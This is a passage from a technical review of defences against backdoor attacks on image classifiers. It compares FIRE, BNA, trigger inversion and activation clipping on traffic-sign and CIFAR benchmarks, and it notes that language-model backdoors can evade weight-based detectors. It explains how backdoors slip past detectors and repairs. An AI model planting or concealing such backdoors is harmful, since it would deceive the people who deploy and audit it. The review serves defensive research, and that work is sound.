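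| Dataset and attack | ZIP | ShrinkPad | FIRE, 1st image | FIRE, 10th image | Known trigger, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 27.2 | 67.4 | 22.6 | 86.2 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 45.0 | 33.8 | 25.4 | 64.0 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Blind | 0.6 | 26.9 | 3.8 | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Bpp | 63.2 | 75.9 | 29.4 | 78.2 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10, FTrojan | 61.0 | 78.9 | 29.4 | 67.7 | 93.5 |
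| CIFAR-10, InputAware | 40.2 | 62.4 | 24.6 | 72.1 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 33.6 | 65.6 | 17.6 | 71.4 | 89.7 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 6.3 | 27.1 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 31.3 | 4.1 | 34.6 | 61.9 | 95.6 |
| GTSRB, Blind | 27.7 | 33.7 | 21.9 | 49.0 | 57.0 |
| GTSRB, Bpp | 69.9 | 28.2 | 85.3 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| GTSRB, FTrojan | 67.6 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 97.9 |
| GTSRB, InputAware | 50.4 | 58.5 | 71.2 | 61.9 | 84.1 |
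| GTSRB, WaNet | 31.3 | 41.7 | 20.3 | 42.3 | 96.1 |

By the tenth image, FIRE did better than ZIP in all 21 settings and better than ShrinkPad in all but two, which were FTrojan on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB with PreActResNet18. Resizing probably disrupts FTrojan's frequency-based trigger. Across the 21 settings, FIRE averaged 70.3% poisoned accuracy at the tenth image, compared with 52.3% for ShrinkPad and 38.9% for ZIP.

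On the first image, however, ShrinkPad did better than FIRE in 17 of the 21 settings, including all 14 on CIFAR-10, and ZIP did better in 12. This matters for a car that may encounter only one stickered sign. The defender can avoid this weakness by using ShrinkPad to make FIRE's corrupted copies and setting λ to 0. The first repaired image then has exactly the features of its shrunken copy, so the output is the same as ShrinkPad's. When Ahlers and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first image matched ShrinkPad's, and it rose with further images for six of the seven attacks.

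On GTSRB, three attacks became harder to correct as the stream went on. From the first image to the tenth, poisoned accuracy fell from 85.28% to 82.66% for Bpp, from 79.16% to 76.37% for FTrojan, and from 71.20% to 61.89% for InputAware. The formula for h̃_t probably explains why. The first repair uses the image's own blurred copy, which works well on traffic signs if blurring destroys the trigger. The tenth mostly uses the unblurred image minus an average shift, so it keeps any part of the trigger's effect that is specific to that image. This explanation fits Bpp and InputAware, since subtracting even the true average direction left them more than 11 points below clean accuracy on GTSRB. It fits FTrojan less well, because subtracting the true direction recovers 97.9% of its images at the first convolution.

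### What the estimate costs

The gap between the last two columns shows how much FIRE loses because it isn't given the trigger or the best layer. Using a known trigger and the best layer recovers 88.5% of triggered images on average over all 21 settings, about 18 points more than FIRE at the tenth image. The gap ranges from 2.3 points for Bpp on GTSRB to 53.8 for WaNet on the same dataset.

Estimation error explains only part of this, because FIRE also has to choose the layer, and it chooses the first one where subtraction changes the label. WaNet on GTSRB suggests how much this rule can reduce recovery. Even with the true direction, subtraction recovers 26.75% of the images at the first convolution and 21.40% after the first block, compared with 96.14% after the second block. Any label change at the first two points ends the search, and most of the new labels there are likely to be wrong.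 These early changes also keep the images out of the averages at the second block, where the repair would work.

For Blended, the best layer is the first one FIRE tries, yet FIRE loses between 29 and 34 points in all three configurations. Stopping too early cannot explain this loss, so the estimate must be poor at that layer.

### Speed, and how far to trust the comparison

On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, FIRE took 11.5 to 26.2 milliseconds per image, plus a one-time setup of 205 to 241 milliseconds. ShrinkPad took 2.7 to 5.3 milliseconds per image, and ZIP took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 20 metres while ZIP processes one sign, and less than 40 centimetres while FIRE does. All these times exclude the detector's own running time.

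ZIP's speed disadvantage is smaller when images can be processed in batches. Shi and colleagues tile small images into a large one and purify them together. A diffusion model that accepts 256 × 256 pixels can process 64 CIFAR-10 images at once, so a 1.4-second run would take about 22 milliseconds per image, roughly the same as FIRE. A hospital could use this to classify a day's scans overnight, but a car has to classify each image as it arrives.

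The accuracy comparison with ZIP is less reliable than the speed comparison. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) retested ZIP on ResNet-34 networks, and its figures are much closer to Shi and colleagues' than to Ahlers and colleagues'. The table gives ZIP's poisoned accuracy in percent.

| Measured by | BadNets, CIFAR-10 | Blended, CIFAR-10 | BadNets, GTSRB | Blended, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
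| Shi and colleagues | 79.1 | 58.0 | 96.0 | 81.3 |
| Yu and colleagues | 82.1 | 58.1 | 88.3 | 66.6 |
| Ahlers and colleagues | 27.2 | 45.0 | 6.3 | 31.3 |

Sampling error cannot explain a difference of more than 80 points for BadNets on GTSRB. ZIP's GTSRB figures in the FIRE benchmark are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test on 256 images, but a sample that small would account for only a few points. Patch size may matter more. The SemPurify experiments used a random patch of 2 × 2 pixels, while Ahlers and colleagues used the BackdoorBench default of 3 × 3. A larger patch survives blurring better, and ZIP passes on whatever survives. If patch size is the cause, ZIP is sensitive to details of the attack that the defender cannot control. But the published figures mean that ZIP can equal or exceed FIRE's 87.0% for BadNets on GTSRB, so FIRE's lead in accuracy may not carry over to other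 versions of the attack.

ShrinkPad's figures vary less. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues measured 57.9%, compared with 67.4% in the FIRE benchmark. On GTSRB, they measured 41.8%, compared with 27.1% in the FIRE benchmark.

Newer purifiers also seem to have caught up with FIRE in accuracy. SemPurify blurs the image as ZIP does, but guides the restoration with features and word tags that a separate image-tagging model extracts from the original photograph. Over five attacks, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet, its average poisoned accuracy was 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and 85.8% on GTSRB. It works from the first image and needs no detector. However, because it alters every image, it lowers average clean accuracy on GTSRB from 98.1% to 90.8%. It took 0.51 seconds to process a 256 × 256 image, compared with 1.04 seconds for ZIP in the same test. Yu and colleagues did not compare SemPurify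 with FIRE, and the networks and attack settings differ, so the results only suggest that the two methods have similar accuracy. FIRE is still much faster for a single image.

### When the detector is wrong

The main benchmark assumes that every flagged image carries the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues also tested streams in which 10% or 20% of the flagged images were clean, using PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Average poisoned accuracy at the tenth image fell from 72.78% with no clean images to 71.56% at 10% and 68.52% at 20%. The largest drops at 20% were 12.44 points for WaNet, 8.56 for Blind and 8.00 for InputAware.

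Two attacks became easier to correct when a fifth of the stream was clean. Poisoned accuracy rose from 64.00% to 69.67% for Blended and from 67.67% to 72.00% for FTrojan. Clean images add no displacement to the average, so they shorten the estimated direction. If a share c of the flagged images is clean, the trigger's part of the estimate shrinks to 1 − c of its length, much as if the defender had lowered α. The setting α = 1 may therefore be too strong for these two attacks, perhaps because the estimate also contains damage from the blurring. A defender who sees implausible labels on repaired images could try a lower α.

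An error rate of 20% is also mild, because if triggers are rare, most of the flagged images may be clean.

The clean reference set is less of a constraint, since about ten images are enough for most attacks. This is partly because any error in the clean centroid is multiplied by λ in the estimate, and the default λ of 0.5 halves it.

These tests measure how well FIRE repairs the stream as a whole, but a false alarm can also directly harm the flagged image, because its original label was probably correct and FIRE searches for a layer where the label changes. The InstantForget experiments suggest how large the harm could be, although InstantForget's correction is cruder. Yu flagged images whose features were unusually far from the clean average, after allowing for how much clean features normally vary in each direction. The detector caught 92.6% of triggered images on average over four attacks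 and wrongly flagged 9.5% of clean ones. After the correction, clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%. FIRE's correction is meant to preserve the image's content, so it may do less harm per false alarm, but it moves the first images in a stream almost as far.

Images the detector misses are a separate loss, because FIRE is never applied to them and they keep the network's original label. Yu's detector found only 72.2% of WaNet images. If FIRE recovered 71.4% of those, as it did at the tenth image on CIFAR-10, about half of all WaNet images would get the right label. With the same settings, the detector's average detection rate fell to 27.2% on EfficientNet-B0 and 10.1% on VGG16-BN, so a defender should measure detection on her own architecture before relying on any repair that depends on it.

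### The risk in accepting the first changed label

FIRE's stopping rule needs neither the true label nor the target class. It rests on the assumption that the network's original label is wrong. If so, changing the label can't make the result worse, though it can replace one mistake with another.

The assumption fails in three cases. The detector may have flagged a clean image. The trigger may have failed, so the network read the sign correctly despite the sticker. Or the image may already belong to the target class, as when someone puts the sticker on a real speed limit sign. In each case the original label can be correct, and any change the rule accepts then replaces it with a wrong one.

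The Blind attack on GTSRB illustrates the second case, because the badly trained network already had a poisoned accuracy of 41.23%, meaning it gave that share of triggered images their true label. FIRE's first repairs reduced this to 21.88%, but it had risen to 49.01% by the tenth image. ZIP and ShrinkPad also left it below 41.23%, so FIRE is not the only defence that can lower poisoned accuracy.

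A simple safeguard would be to repair a flagged image only if the network has assigned it to the suspected target class. If a flagged image has any other label, the trigger probably hasn't changed that label, so it can be kept. This would protect most images on which the trigger failed, and many clean images flagged by mistake, from unnecessary repair. It would not protect clean images that really belong to the target class, and it assumes the backdoor has only one target.

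As a second safeguard, against a poor choice of layer, FIRE could compute a repaired label at every candidate layer and accept a new label only if two neighbouring layers produce it. For WaNet, subtracting the true direction works well at both the second and third blocks, so they should often produce the same label, and mistaken labels from the first convolution would have less influence. Each layer's averages would also include every flagged image, which would improve the later layers' estimates. However, FIRE could no longer stop early, so each image would take somewhat longer. InputAware would be a difficult case, because on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18 only the last block gives good results, and no neighbouring layer would produce the same label.

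## Restoring activation statistics once the trigger has been reconstructed

FIRE learns from flagged inputs, so it cannot correct a network until triggered images arrive. *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025, the journal version of their 2023 preprint) presents BNA (batch normalization alteration), which repairs a network before anyone uses it, using only clean images and a reconstructed trigger. BNA adds the trigger to clean images, measures how the distribution of each neuron's activations changes, and rescales the neuron to restore the clean distribution. This corrects the distribution's spread as well as its centre, whereas subtracting an average displacement corrects only the centre.

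### From a suspect network to a repaired copy

The defender starts with a trained network and a small clean reference set, and doesn't know whether the network has a backdoor. She then goes through five steps:

1. For every ordered pair of classes, search for the smallest change that sends clean images of the first class to the second.
2. Compare the sizes of these changes. If one pair needs a far smaller change than the rest, treat its second class as a target class. If no pair stands out, leave the network alone.
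3. For each target class, reconstruct a single trigger using clean images from all the source classes found in step 2, and add it to those images.
4. Run the images through the network with and without the trigger, and make two histograms of each neuron's activations.
5. Adjust a transformation at each neuron until the triggered histogram is as close as possible to the clean one.

The transformation of an activation z is

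h(z) = max{min{(z − μ)/s, ω}, υ},

where μ shifts the activation, s rescales it, and ω and υ clip extreme values. Many networks already contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a stored mean from each activation and divide by a stored standard deviation. In such networks, Li and colleagues adjust only those two stored numbers. ResNet-18 has fewer than 10,000 of them, compared with about 11 million trained weights. Fitting them took less than three minutes on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

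Li and colleagues compare whole histograms because activations often do not follow a bell curve, so two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still differ. They measure the gap by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the bins. Counting each activation as either inside or outside a bin provides no useful gradient for optimisation, so they replace the count with a smooth function that is close to 1 inside the bin and close to 0 outside. Doubling the bin width, or varying the sharpness of the smooth function a hundredfold, changed poisoned accuracy by less than half a point.

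### Which inputs get the repaired label

The defender keeps the original network f and makes one repaired copy g_t for each detected target class t. Every input goes through f first, and f's label stands unless it is a detected target class. If f outputs t, the defender also runs the input through g_t and uses the label from g_t, treating the input as triggered if that label is not t.

Suppose the target class is "speed limit". If a stop sign has the sticker, f labels it "speed limit" and g_t labels it "stop", so the output is "stop". An ordinary stop sign never reaches g_t. Only inputs that f assigns to t need a second pass. The same restriction to the target class would protect FIRE from some of its mistakes.

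Real speed limit signs also go through g_t, and the correction can cause the network to misclassify them. In the CIFAR-10 tests with a single target class, the rule flagged at least 98.7% of triggered images for six attacks, but it also flagged 11.4% to 19.8% of clean images from the target class.

Overall clean accuracy greatly understates this harm, because only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to the target class. With BadNets, the rule flagged 13.9% of clean target-class images, but clean accuracy fell only from 91.22% to 90.32%. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, clean accuracy fell from 86.26% to 79.41%. If the classes are equally common, the rule can lower clean accuracy by at most about ten points, so a drop of nearly seven implies that about two thirds of the clean target-class images lost a correct label. A defender should therefore measure clean accuracy on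 the target class separately.

### The two-class theorem

To show why matching distributions should restore the right label, Li and colleagues analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. There are two equally common classes, −1 and +1. Clean inputs from class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. Triggered inputs come from class −1, the target is +1, and their distribution has mean −μ + ε and standard deviation σ_b. The network has one hidden layer with batch normalisation and no nonlinearity, so a neuron with weights w computes

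a(x) = γ(w·x − m)/√v + β,

where m and v are the stored mean and variance, and γ and β are trained numbers.

The repair replaces m and v with new values m* and v*, chosen so that triggered inputs produce the same mean and variance as clean inputs from class −1. The variance of w·x is σ²‖w‖² for clean inputs and σ_b²‖w‖² for triggered ones. Making them equal after normalisation requires

σ_b²‖w‖²/v* = σ²‖w‖²/v, and therefore v* = (σ_b/σ)² v.

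Making the means equal then gives

m* = (σ_b/σ)m + (σ_b/σ − 1)w·μ + w·ε.

The preprint by Li and colleagues and the journal version both print v* = (σ_b/σ)v, which should be v* = (σ_b/σ)²v. The error does not affect the theorem, because the formula for m* and the proof in the preprint both use √(v*/v) = σ_b/σ, which is true only with the square.

One neuron shows the difference. Let γ = 1, β = 0, m = 0 and v = 1, so that the activation is simply w·x. On clean images from the source class, it has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. On triggered images, it has mean 6 and standard deviation 0.5. Then σ_b/σ = 0.5, w·μ = −2 and w·ε = 4, which gives v* = 0.25 and m* = 5. A triggered activation of 6.5 becomes

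(6.5 − 5)/0.5 = 3.

The correction moves the activation from one standard deviation above the triggered mean to one standard deviation above the clean mean. Subtracting the average displacement of 4 would have given 2.5. The printed formula gives v* = 0.5, which maps 6.5 to about 2.12 and the average triggered activation to 1.41 instead of the correct value of 2.

A partial repair sets the stored mean to αm + (1 − α)m* and the stored standard deviation to α√v + (1 − α)√v*, where α ranges from 0 (full repair) to 1 (no repair). Li and colleagues prove that poisoned accuracy falls steadily as α rises, assuming that the network misclassifies less than half of each class, the attack succeeds more than half the time, and σ_b ≤ σ.

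The network chooses class −1 when that class's score is higher than the other's. The difference between the scores is Gaussian, so poisoned accuracy depends only on its mean divided by its standard deviation. With the corrected formula, this ratio is linear in α. At α = 0 it is positive, because triggered inputs then behave like clean inputs from class −1, most of which the network classifies correctly. At α = 1 it is negative, because the attack usually succeeds. The ratio therefore falls steadily as α goes from 0 to 1, and poisoned accuracy falls with it. This argument does not assume σ_b ≤ σ, so the result also holds for triggers that increase the spread.

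The theorem applies less directly to real networks than its mild assumptions suggest, because it has one source class, while BNA pools images from all the source classes it finds. Suppose a neuron averages 1 on stop signs and 3 on warning signs, and the trigger moves these averages to 7 and 5. Subtracting 4 gives 3 and 1. With equal numbers of each sign and the same spread, the pooled histogram matches the clean one exactly, even though the two classes have swapped averages.

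A smaller divergence does not guarantee better recovery in practice. Li and colleagues compared BNA with the fine-tuning step of Neural Cleanse, which retrains the network on images that carry the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels. For BadNets, fine-tuning reduced the total variation just before the final layer from 8,877 to 775, while BNA reduced it only to 2,464. But BNA recovered 88.35% of triggered images, compared with 85.32% for fine-tuning. They attribute this to fine-tuning on little data, which also made the network worse at classifying clean images and so limited how well it could classify triggered ones.

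### Results against defences that change the weights

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and gave each defence 1,000 clean images, 100 per class. The table shows results, in percent, for attacks with one target class. In the single-pixel attack, the trigger changes one pixel. In the label-consistent attack, the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. The last column gives the highest poisoned accuracy that any competing defence reached by fine-tuning or pruning the network.

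| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after BNA | Attack success after BNA | Poisoned accuracy after BNA | Best competing defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.2 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 88.4 | 85.3 |
| Chessboard | 91.4 | 90.7 | 1.3 | 87.9 | 86.6 |
| Single pixel | 91.4 | 90.6 | 1.0 | 88.6 | 85.7 |
| WaNet | 90.3 | 89.5 | 0.4 | 85.3 | 82.8 |
| Label-consistent | 90.6 | 89.7 | 5.9 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
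| Blended | 92.6 | 89.4 | 12.8 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| SIG | 92.7 | 87.2 | 1.6 | 33.6 | 32.7 |

BNA had the highest poisoned accuracy every time, though sometimes by only a point or two. The best competitor varied by attack, and a defender can't know in advance which one it will be. Across the six attacks in the main comparison (the first four in the table and two other faint patterns), BNA averaged 87.2% and Neural Cleanse's fine-tuning averaged 83.4%.

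After the repair, SIG succeeded on fewer than 2% of triggered images, but about two thirds of them still got a wrong label.

Li and colleagues also tested backdoors that send each class to the next one. With BNA, accuracy on poisoned images stayed between 85% and 90%. But every class is a target in this attack, so every clean image also goes through a repaired copy of the network. Clean accuracy fell from 90.98% to 86.15% with the chessboard trigger.

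The comparison favours BNA in one respect, because the competing defences were designed for more data. Neural Cleanse originally used 10% of the training set and NAD used 5%, while the 1,000 images here amount to 2%. Li and colleagues tuned the competitors' settings to get their best results, though. The experiments are good evidence for BNA when clean data is scarce, but they do not show that it would outperform them when data is plentiful.

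BNA's advantage grew when Li and colleagues cut the clean set to ten images per class. On the CIFAR-10 network with BadNets, BNA recovered 88.07% of triggered images, while Neural Cleanse's fine-tuning recovered 68.42% and NAD only 10.07%. On a face-recognition network with 18 identities, the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time after fine-tuning with Neural Cleanse or I-BAU. After BNA, it succeeded 0.46% of the time, and poisoned accuracy was 88.89%.

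On GTSRB, BNA recovered between 89.5% and 94.5% of triggered images across five attacks. CIFAR-100 was harder, with clean accuracy of about 68% and poisoned accuracy between 52.2% and 65.3%. The text of the journal article reports attack success below 1.3% in all these tests, but its table lists 5.24% for the chessboard trigger on CIFAR-100.

### What trigger inversion searches for

BNA fits its correction to the reconstructed trigger, so the repair depends on whether that trigger moves the features as the real one does.

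Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, look for a small patch. For each class t, they search for a mask m, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern p to put there. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp,

and the search minimises the classification loss L(f(x′), t) plus a penalty λ|m| on the size of the mask. In a backdoored network, the target class should need an unusually small mask, because the backdoor provides a shortcut into it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest pattern that works may differ from the one the attacker used. The method also assumes a fixed pattern in the pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that it therefore misses triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

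BTI-DBF, from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, starts from the clean features, which the defender can observe directly. It first learns a mask m over the features h(x), minimising

L(g(m ⊙ h(x)), y) − L(g((1 − m) ⊙ h(x)), y),

where ⊙ multiplies the mask and features entry by entry. The selected features should be enough to give the correct label y, and the remaining ones should give a wrong label. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to make small changes to images that leave the selected features alone and change the others as much as possible. It does not need to try every class as a possible target, which makes it faster.

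### When inversion misses the backdoor

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) identified a flaw in the first step of BTI-DBF. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so it can fill with ones, leaving no features for the generator to change. They added a penalty on the mask's size and tested both versions alongside Neural Cleanse on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of 20 backdoored networks each method detected.

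| Method | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | InputAware | Bpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 20 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF, original | 5 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF with the size penalty | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse and the original BTI-DBF fail on almost entirely different attacks. The corrected BTI-DBF is the best choice of the three on this network, but on another architecture, VGG16, it flagged 6 of 20 networks that had no backdoor.

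These failures matter for BNA because a defender who used Neural Cleanse would have left every InputAware network unrepaired. Li and colleagues did not test InputAware, and their experiments make inversion easier than it would be in practice. They used the Neural Cleanse search for patch triggers, but for subtler triggers they searched for the smallest perturbation added to the image. They also lowered the detection threshold for WaNet from 7 to 3 times the typical deviation from the median. Both choices relied on knowing the type of attack. A real defender would have to run both searches and choose one threshold for all attacks.

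The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a large US research programme on backdoor detection, found that inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's test rounds. It worked less well when several triggers led to the same target, or when a trigger looked like ordinary data. BNA can handle several backdoors with different targets because it makes a repaired copy for each target class. But it reconstructs only one trigger per target, so a second trigger for the same class could still work after the repair.

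Inversion may also need more images than the repair itself. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a detector for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When only 500 images were available for inversion, the reconstructed trigger's success fell by 5–10%, and with 100 it fell by 50–60%. BNA did work with 100 images against BadNets on CIFAR-10, but the small patch BadNets uses as a trigger is probably the easiest case.

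### What a poor reconstruction does to the repair

If the reconstructed trigger moves the mean of the neuron in the worked example from 2 only to 4, without changing its spread, BNA learns to subtract 2. A real triggered activation of 6.5 then becomes 4.5 when it should be 3, and half of the average displacement remains. If the reconstructed trigger acts through different neurons from the real one, BNA corrects neurons that the real trigger never disturbed and leaves the backdoor's effect in place. *REFINE* (2025) describes both of these failures in BTI-DBF, a related defence that trains a generator to remove reconstructed triggers from images. BTI-DBF reconstructed a BadNets patch well, but its version of a Blended trigger was very different from the original, and the defence left much of the real pattern in the image.

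BNA can work even when the reconstruction doesn't look like the trigger. WaNet warps the image, but the search that Li and colleagues used can only add a perturbation. BNA still recovered 85.3% of the warped images, presumably because the reconstructed perturbation shifted the features in much the same way as the warp.

A reconstructed trigger can activate the backdoor and still give BNA the wrong correction, because it may reach the target class through different internal activations from those the planted trigger causes. According to *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026), patterns unlike the planted trigger can activate the same backdoor, and attackers can make a trigger harder to recover without weakening it much. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes a particularly harmful case, in which an attacker hides the trigger among features of the source class and the inversion recovers those features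 instead. If the source class were stop signs, BNA would then correct features that help the network identify them.

Unlearning seems to tolerate poor reconstructions better. *Isolate Trigger* cites earlier work in which unlearning with random images as triggers reduced attack success below 30%, provided the defender knew the target class. Unlearning trains the network on correct labels, which can compensate for a crude trigger. BNA fits its correction without labels, so it has no label errors to indicate that the correction is wrong.

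Trigger inversion may partly explain BNA's poor result on Blended images. In the layer study by Ahlers and colleagues, subtracting the displacement caused by a known Blended trigger recovered 93.0% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, while BNA recovered 62.5% in a different setup. BNA's poor result on SIG probably has another cause as well, because defences that do not use a reconstructed trigger did just as badly. SIG's wave pattern may make the images harder to recognise.

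A defender who later collects some flagged inputs can check the reconstruction by comparing each neuron's activations on those inputs with its activations on clean images that carry the reconstructed trigger. If the distributions clearly differ and the mix of classes cannot explain the difference, she should refit the correction or switch to a method that uses the flagged inputs themselves.

### Whether to repair a network before finding a backdoor

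To show why detection should come before repair, Li and colleagues applied five other defences to a clean CIFAR-10 network. ANP, a pruning method, reduced clean accuracy by 18.77 points, I-BAU by 6.84 and ARGD by 3.43. BNA would have left this network unchanged, because its detection step found no backdoor. Detection also identifies the target class, which lets the defender keep the original label for most clean inputs.

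The argument is weaker for milder defences. NAD lowered the clean network's accuracy by only 0.64 points, and it recovered 84.98% of BadNets images when the attack had one target class. Li and colleagues object that NAD is not effective enough on poisoned networks, and it recovered only 15.20% when BadNets sent each class to the next. Still, a defender who expects an ordinary single-target attack might reasonably accept a loss of less than one point to avoid relying on a detector.

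Missing a backdoor does much more harm than that, because BNA then changes nothing and the attack works as well as before. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, warns that poisoning a small share of the training data can plant a working backdoor while leaving too weak a signal in the weights for a detector to find.

False detections are a smaller risk, and the defender can sometimes catch them. In one BadNets network, the detector correctly identified class 0 as a source and class 1 as the target, but it also flagged class 8 as a source. The reconstructed triggers measured 3.02 pixels for class 0 and 7.95 for class 8. If both classes had shared a backdoor, one small trigger should have worked for both. The smallest trigger that worked for both measured 27.18 pixels, so Li and colleagues discarded class 8 before fitting the repair.

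## Clipping activations to the range seen on clean inputs

A defender can still use clipping without the flagged inputs that FIRE needs or the reconstructed trigger that BNA needs. She measures how large each activation normally gets on clean inputs, and the network then caps it at that level. This works against many backdoors because the trigger takes effect through activations that clean inputs rarely produce.

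### Why triggers produce large activations

An attacker's poisoned training images usually share one trigger, while the features that identify an ordinary class vary widely. Stop signs, for example, appear at different angles and distances and in different light. According to *MM-BD*, the network therefore overfits to the trigger, responding to it so strongly that the trigger outweighs everything else in the image.

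A linear network shows how strong this response has to be. Suppose its score for class c is w_c·x, and training makes the correct class lead every other class by at least τ on every training image. For a clean stop sign x, with s for "stop" and t for the target class "speed limit", this means

w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ.

The attacker adds a trigger v to the same image and labels it "speed limit", so training also requires

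w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves

w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ.

The trigger alone must favour the target class by at least 2τ, which is twice the lead that training requires for an ordinary image.

Real networks, which are nonlinear, show a similar effect. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined ResNet-18 networks with 11 different backdoors. In the twelfth layer of each, they picked the 1% of neurons that mattered most for triggered images and compared their activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In the backdoored networks, the activations were much larger on triggered images. In a network without a backdoor, adding a BadNets patch to the images did not visibly change the activations.

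### What clipping does to one neuron

Suppose clean inputs give a neuron values between −1 and 2. Clipping replaces its activation z with

max{min{z, 2}, −1}.

If a triggered image gives the neuron a value of 7, clipping lowers it to 2, the top of the clean range. If a triggered image gives a value of 1.9, clipping doesn't change it, because it is already within that range.

Clipping does not restore the value the neuron would have had without the trigger. If that value was 0.5, clipping 7 to 2 still leaves the neuron 1.5 too high. Lowering the upper bound to 1 would leave it only 0.5 too high, but would also change the neuron's value on every clean input where it falls between 1 and 2. A defender therefore wants the tightest bounds that don't noticeably reduce clean accuracy. The methods described here find them by optimising only the bounds, with the network's trained weights fixed.

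A trigger that spreads its effect over many neurons can escape clipping. Suppose a patch raises one neuron from 0.5 to 7, and this neuron has a weight of 2 in the target class's score. The patch adds 13 to the score, and clipping at 2 reduces this to 3. A fainter trigger might raise ten neurons from 0.5 to 1.8, each with a weight of 1. This also adds 13, but clipping removes none of it because every activation stays below 2.

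### Finding the smallest bounds that preserve accuracy

The mitigation step of *MM-BD*, called MM-BM, sets only upper bounds. Most image classifiers use ReLU, a function that turns negative activations into zero, so their activations already have a lower limit. Let z_ℓ be the list of upper bounds at layer ℓ. MM-BM looks for the solution to

minimise Σ_ℓ ‖z_ℓ‖ subject to clean accuracy ≥ π,

where ‖z_ℓ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared bounds at that layer, and π is the lowest acceptable accuracy on the clean reference set, usually 95%.

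Accuracy is hard to optimise directly because it changes only when an image gets a different label. MM-BM therefore minimises

(1/NK) Σ_x Σ_c [s̄_c(x) − s_c(x)]² + λ Σ_ℓ ‖z_ℓ‖.

Here N is the number of clean images, K is the number of classes, s_c(x) is the original network's score for class c, and s̄_c(x) is the score after clipping. The squared differences keep the clipped network's scores close to the original ones on clean images. The sum of norms penalises large bounds, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

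The search starts with bounds so high that they clip nothing. After each step, it checks accuracy on the clean set, increasing λ to tighten the bounds faster if accuracy is at least π and reducing λ otherwise. Matching the original scores also stops the clipped network from becoming increasingly confident about the few clean images available, which could happen if it were fitted to their labels.

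In the CIFAR-10 experiments, MM-BM clipped only three convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, with one bound per filter, so it had a few hundred numbers to fit, using 20 clean images per class. Clipping reduced the success rate of BadNets from 99.9% to 1.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.6%. It reduced the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 91.3% to 9.0%, but the chessboard attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

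The chessboard trigger changes each affected pixel by only 3/255, so the network probably learns to recognise it through small changes in many neurons. To check this, Wang, Xiang and their co-authors fitted the bounds again on triggered images labelled as the target class. These bounds show how large the activations must be for the trigger to work. For BadNets, some neurons in the first layer needed much higher bounds than they did for clean images. For the chessboard, the two sets of bounds were much closer.

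*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of mitigation methods, criticises the penalty on the bounds for ignoring differences in scale between layers. Suppose one layer's activations reach 50 and another's reach 0.5. Lowering the bound by 0.25 can reduce the penalty by the same amount in either layer, but it removes half of the second layer's range and only 0.5% of the first's. MM-BM could therefore clip some layers too tightly and others too loosely. The survey also notes that the MM-BD experiments do not show how much of a triggered image's activations the bounds cut off.

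### Limiting the margin as well as the activations

Wang and colleagues designed MMAC, first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, partly to deal with triggers like the chessboard. It penalises large margins, where the margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. A backdoor makes unusually large margins possible for the target class, and MM-BD uses this to detect backdoors. Many small activation changes can add up to a large margin, so MMAC can penalise their combined effect even when no single activation is unusual.

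MMAC keeps MM-BM's squared-difference term and replaces the penalty on the bounds with

λ (1/K) Σ_c (1/J) Σ_j M_cj, where M_cj = max_x [s̄_c(x) − max_(k≠c) s̄_k(x)].

The expression in square brackets is the margin of class c after clipping. The maximum over x covers every possible image, including noise, so MMAC does not need triggered images. It starts with random pixels and changes them step by step to increase the margin. The search can get stuck at a local maximum, so MMAC repeats it from J random starting points for each class and averages the results.

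The optimisation alternates between images and bounds. It first searches for images with large margins while holding the bounds fixed. It then holds those images fixed and adjusts the bounds to reduce the margins, while keeping the scores of clean images close to their original values. It adjusts λ in the same way as MM-BM.

An extension called MMDF runs both the original and the clipped network on every input. It computes

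S(x) = margin in the original network − margin in the clipped network,

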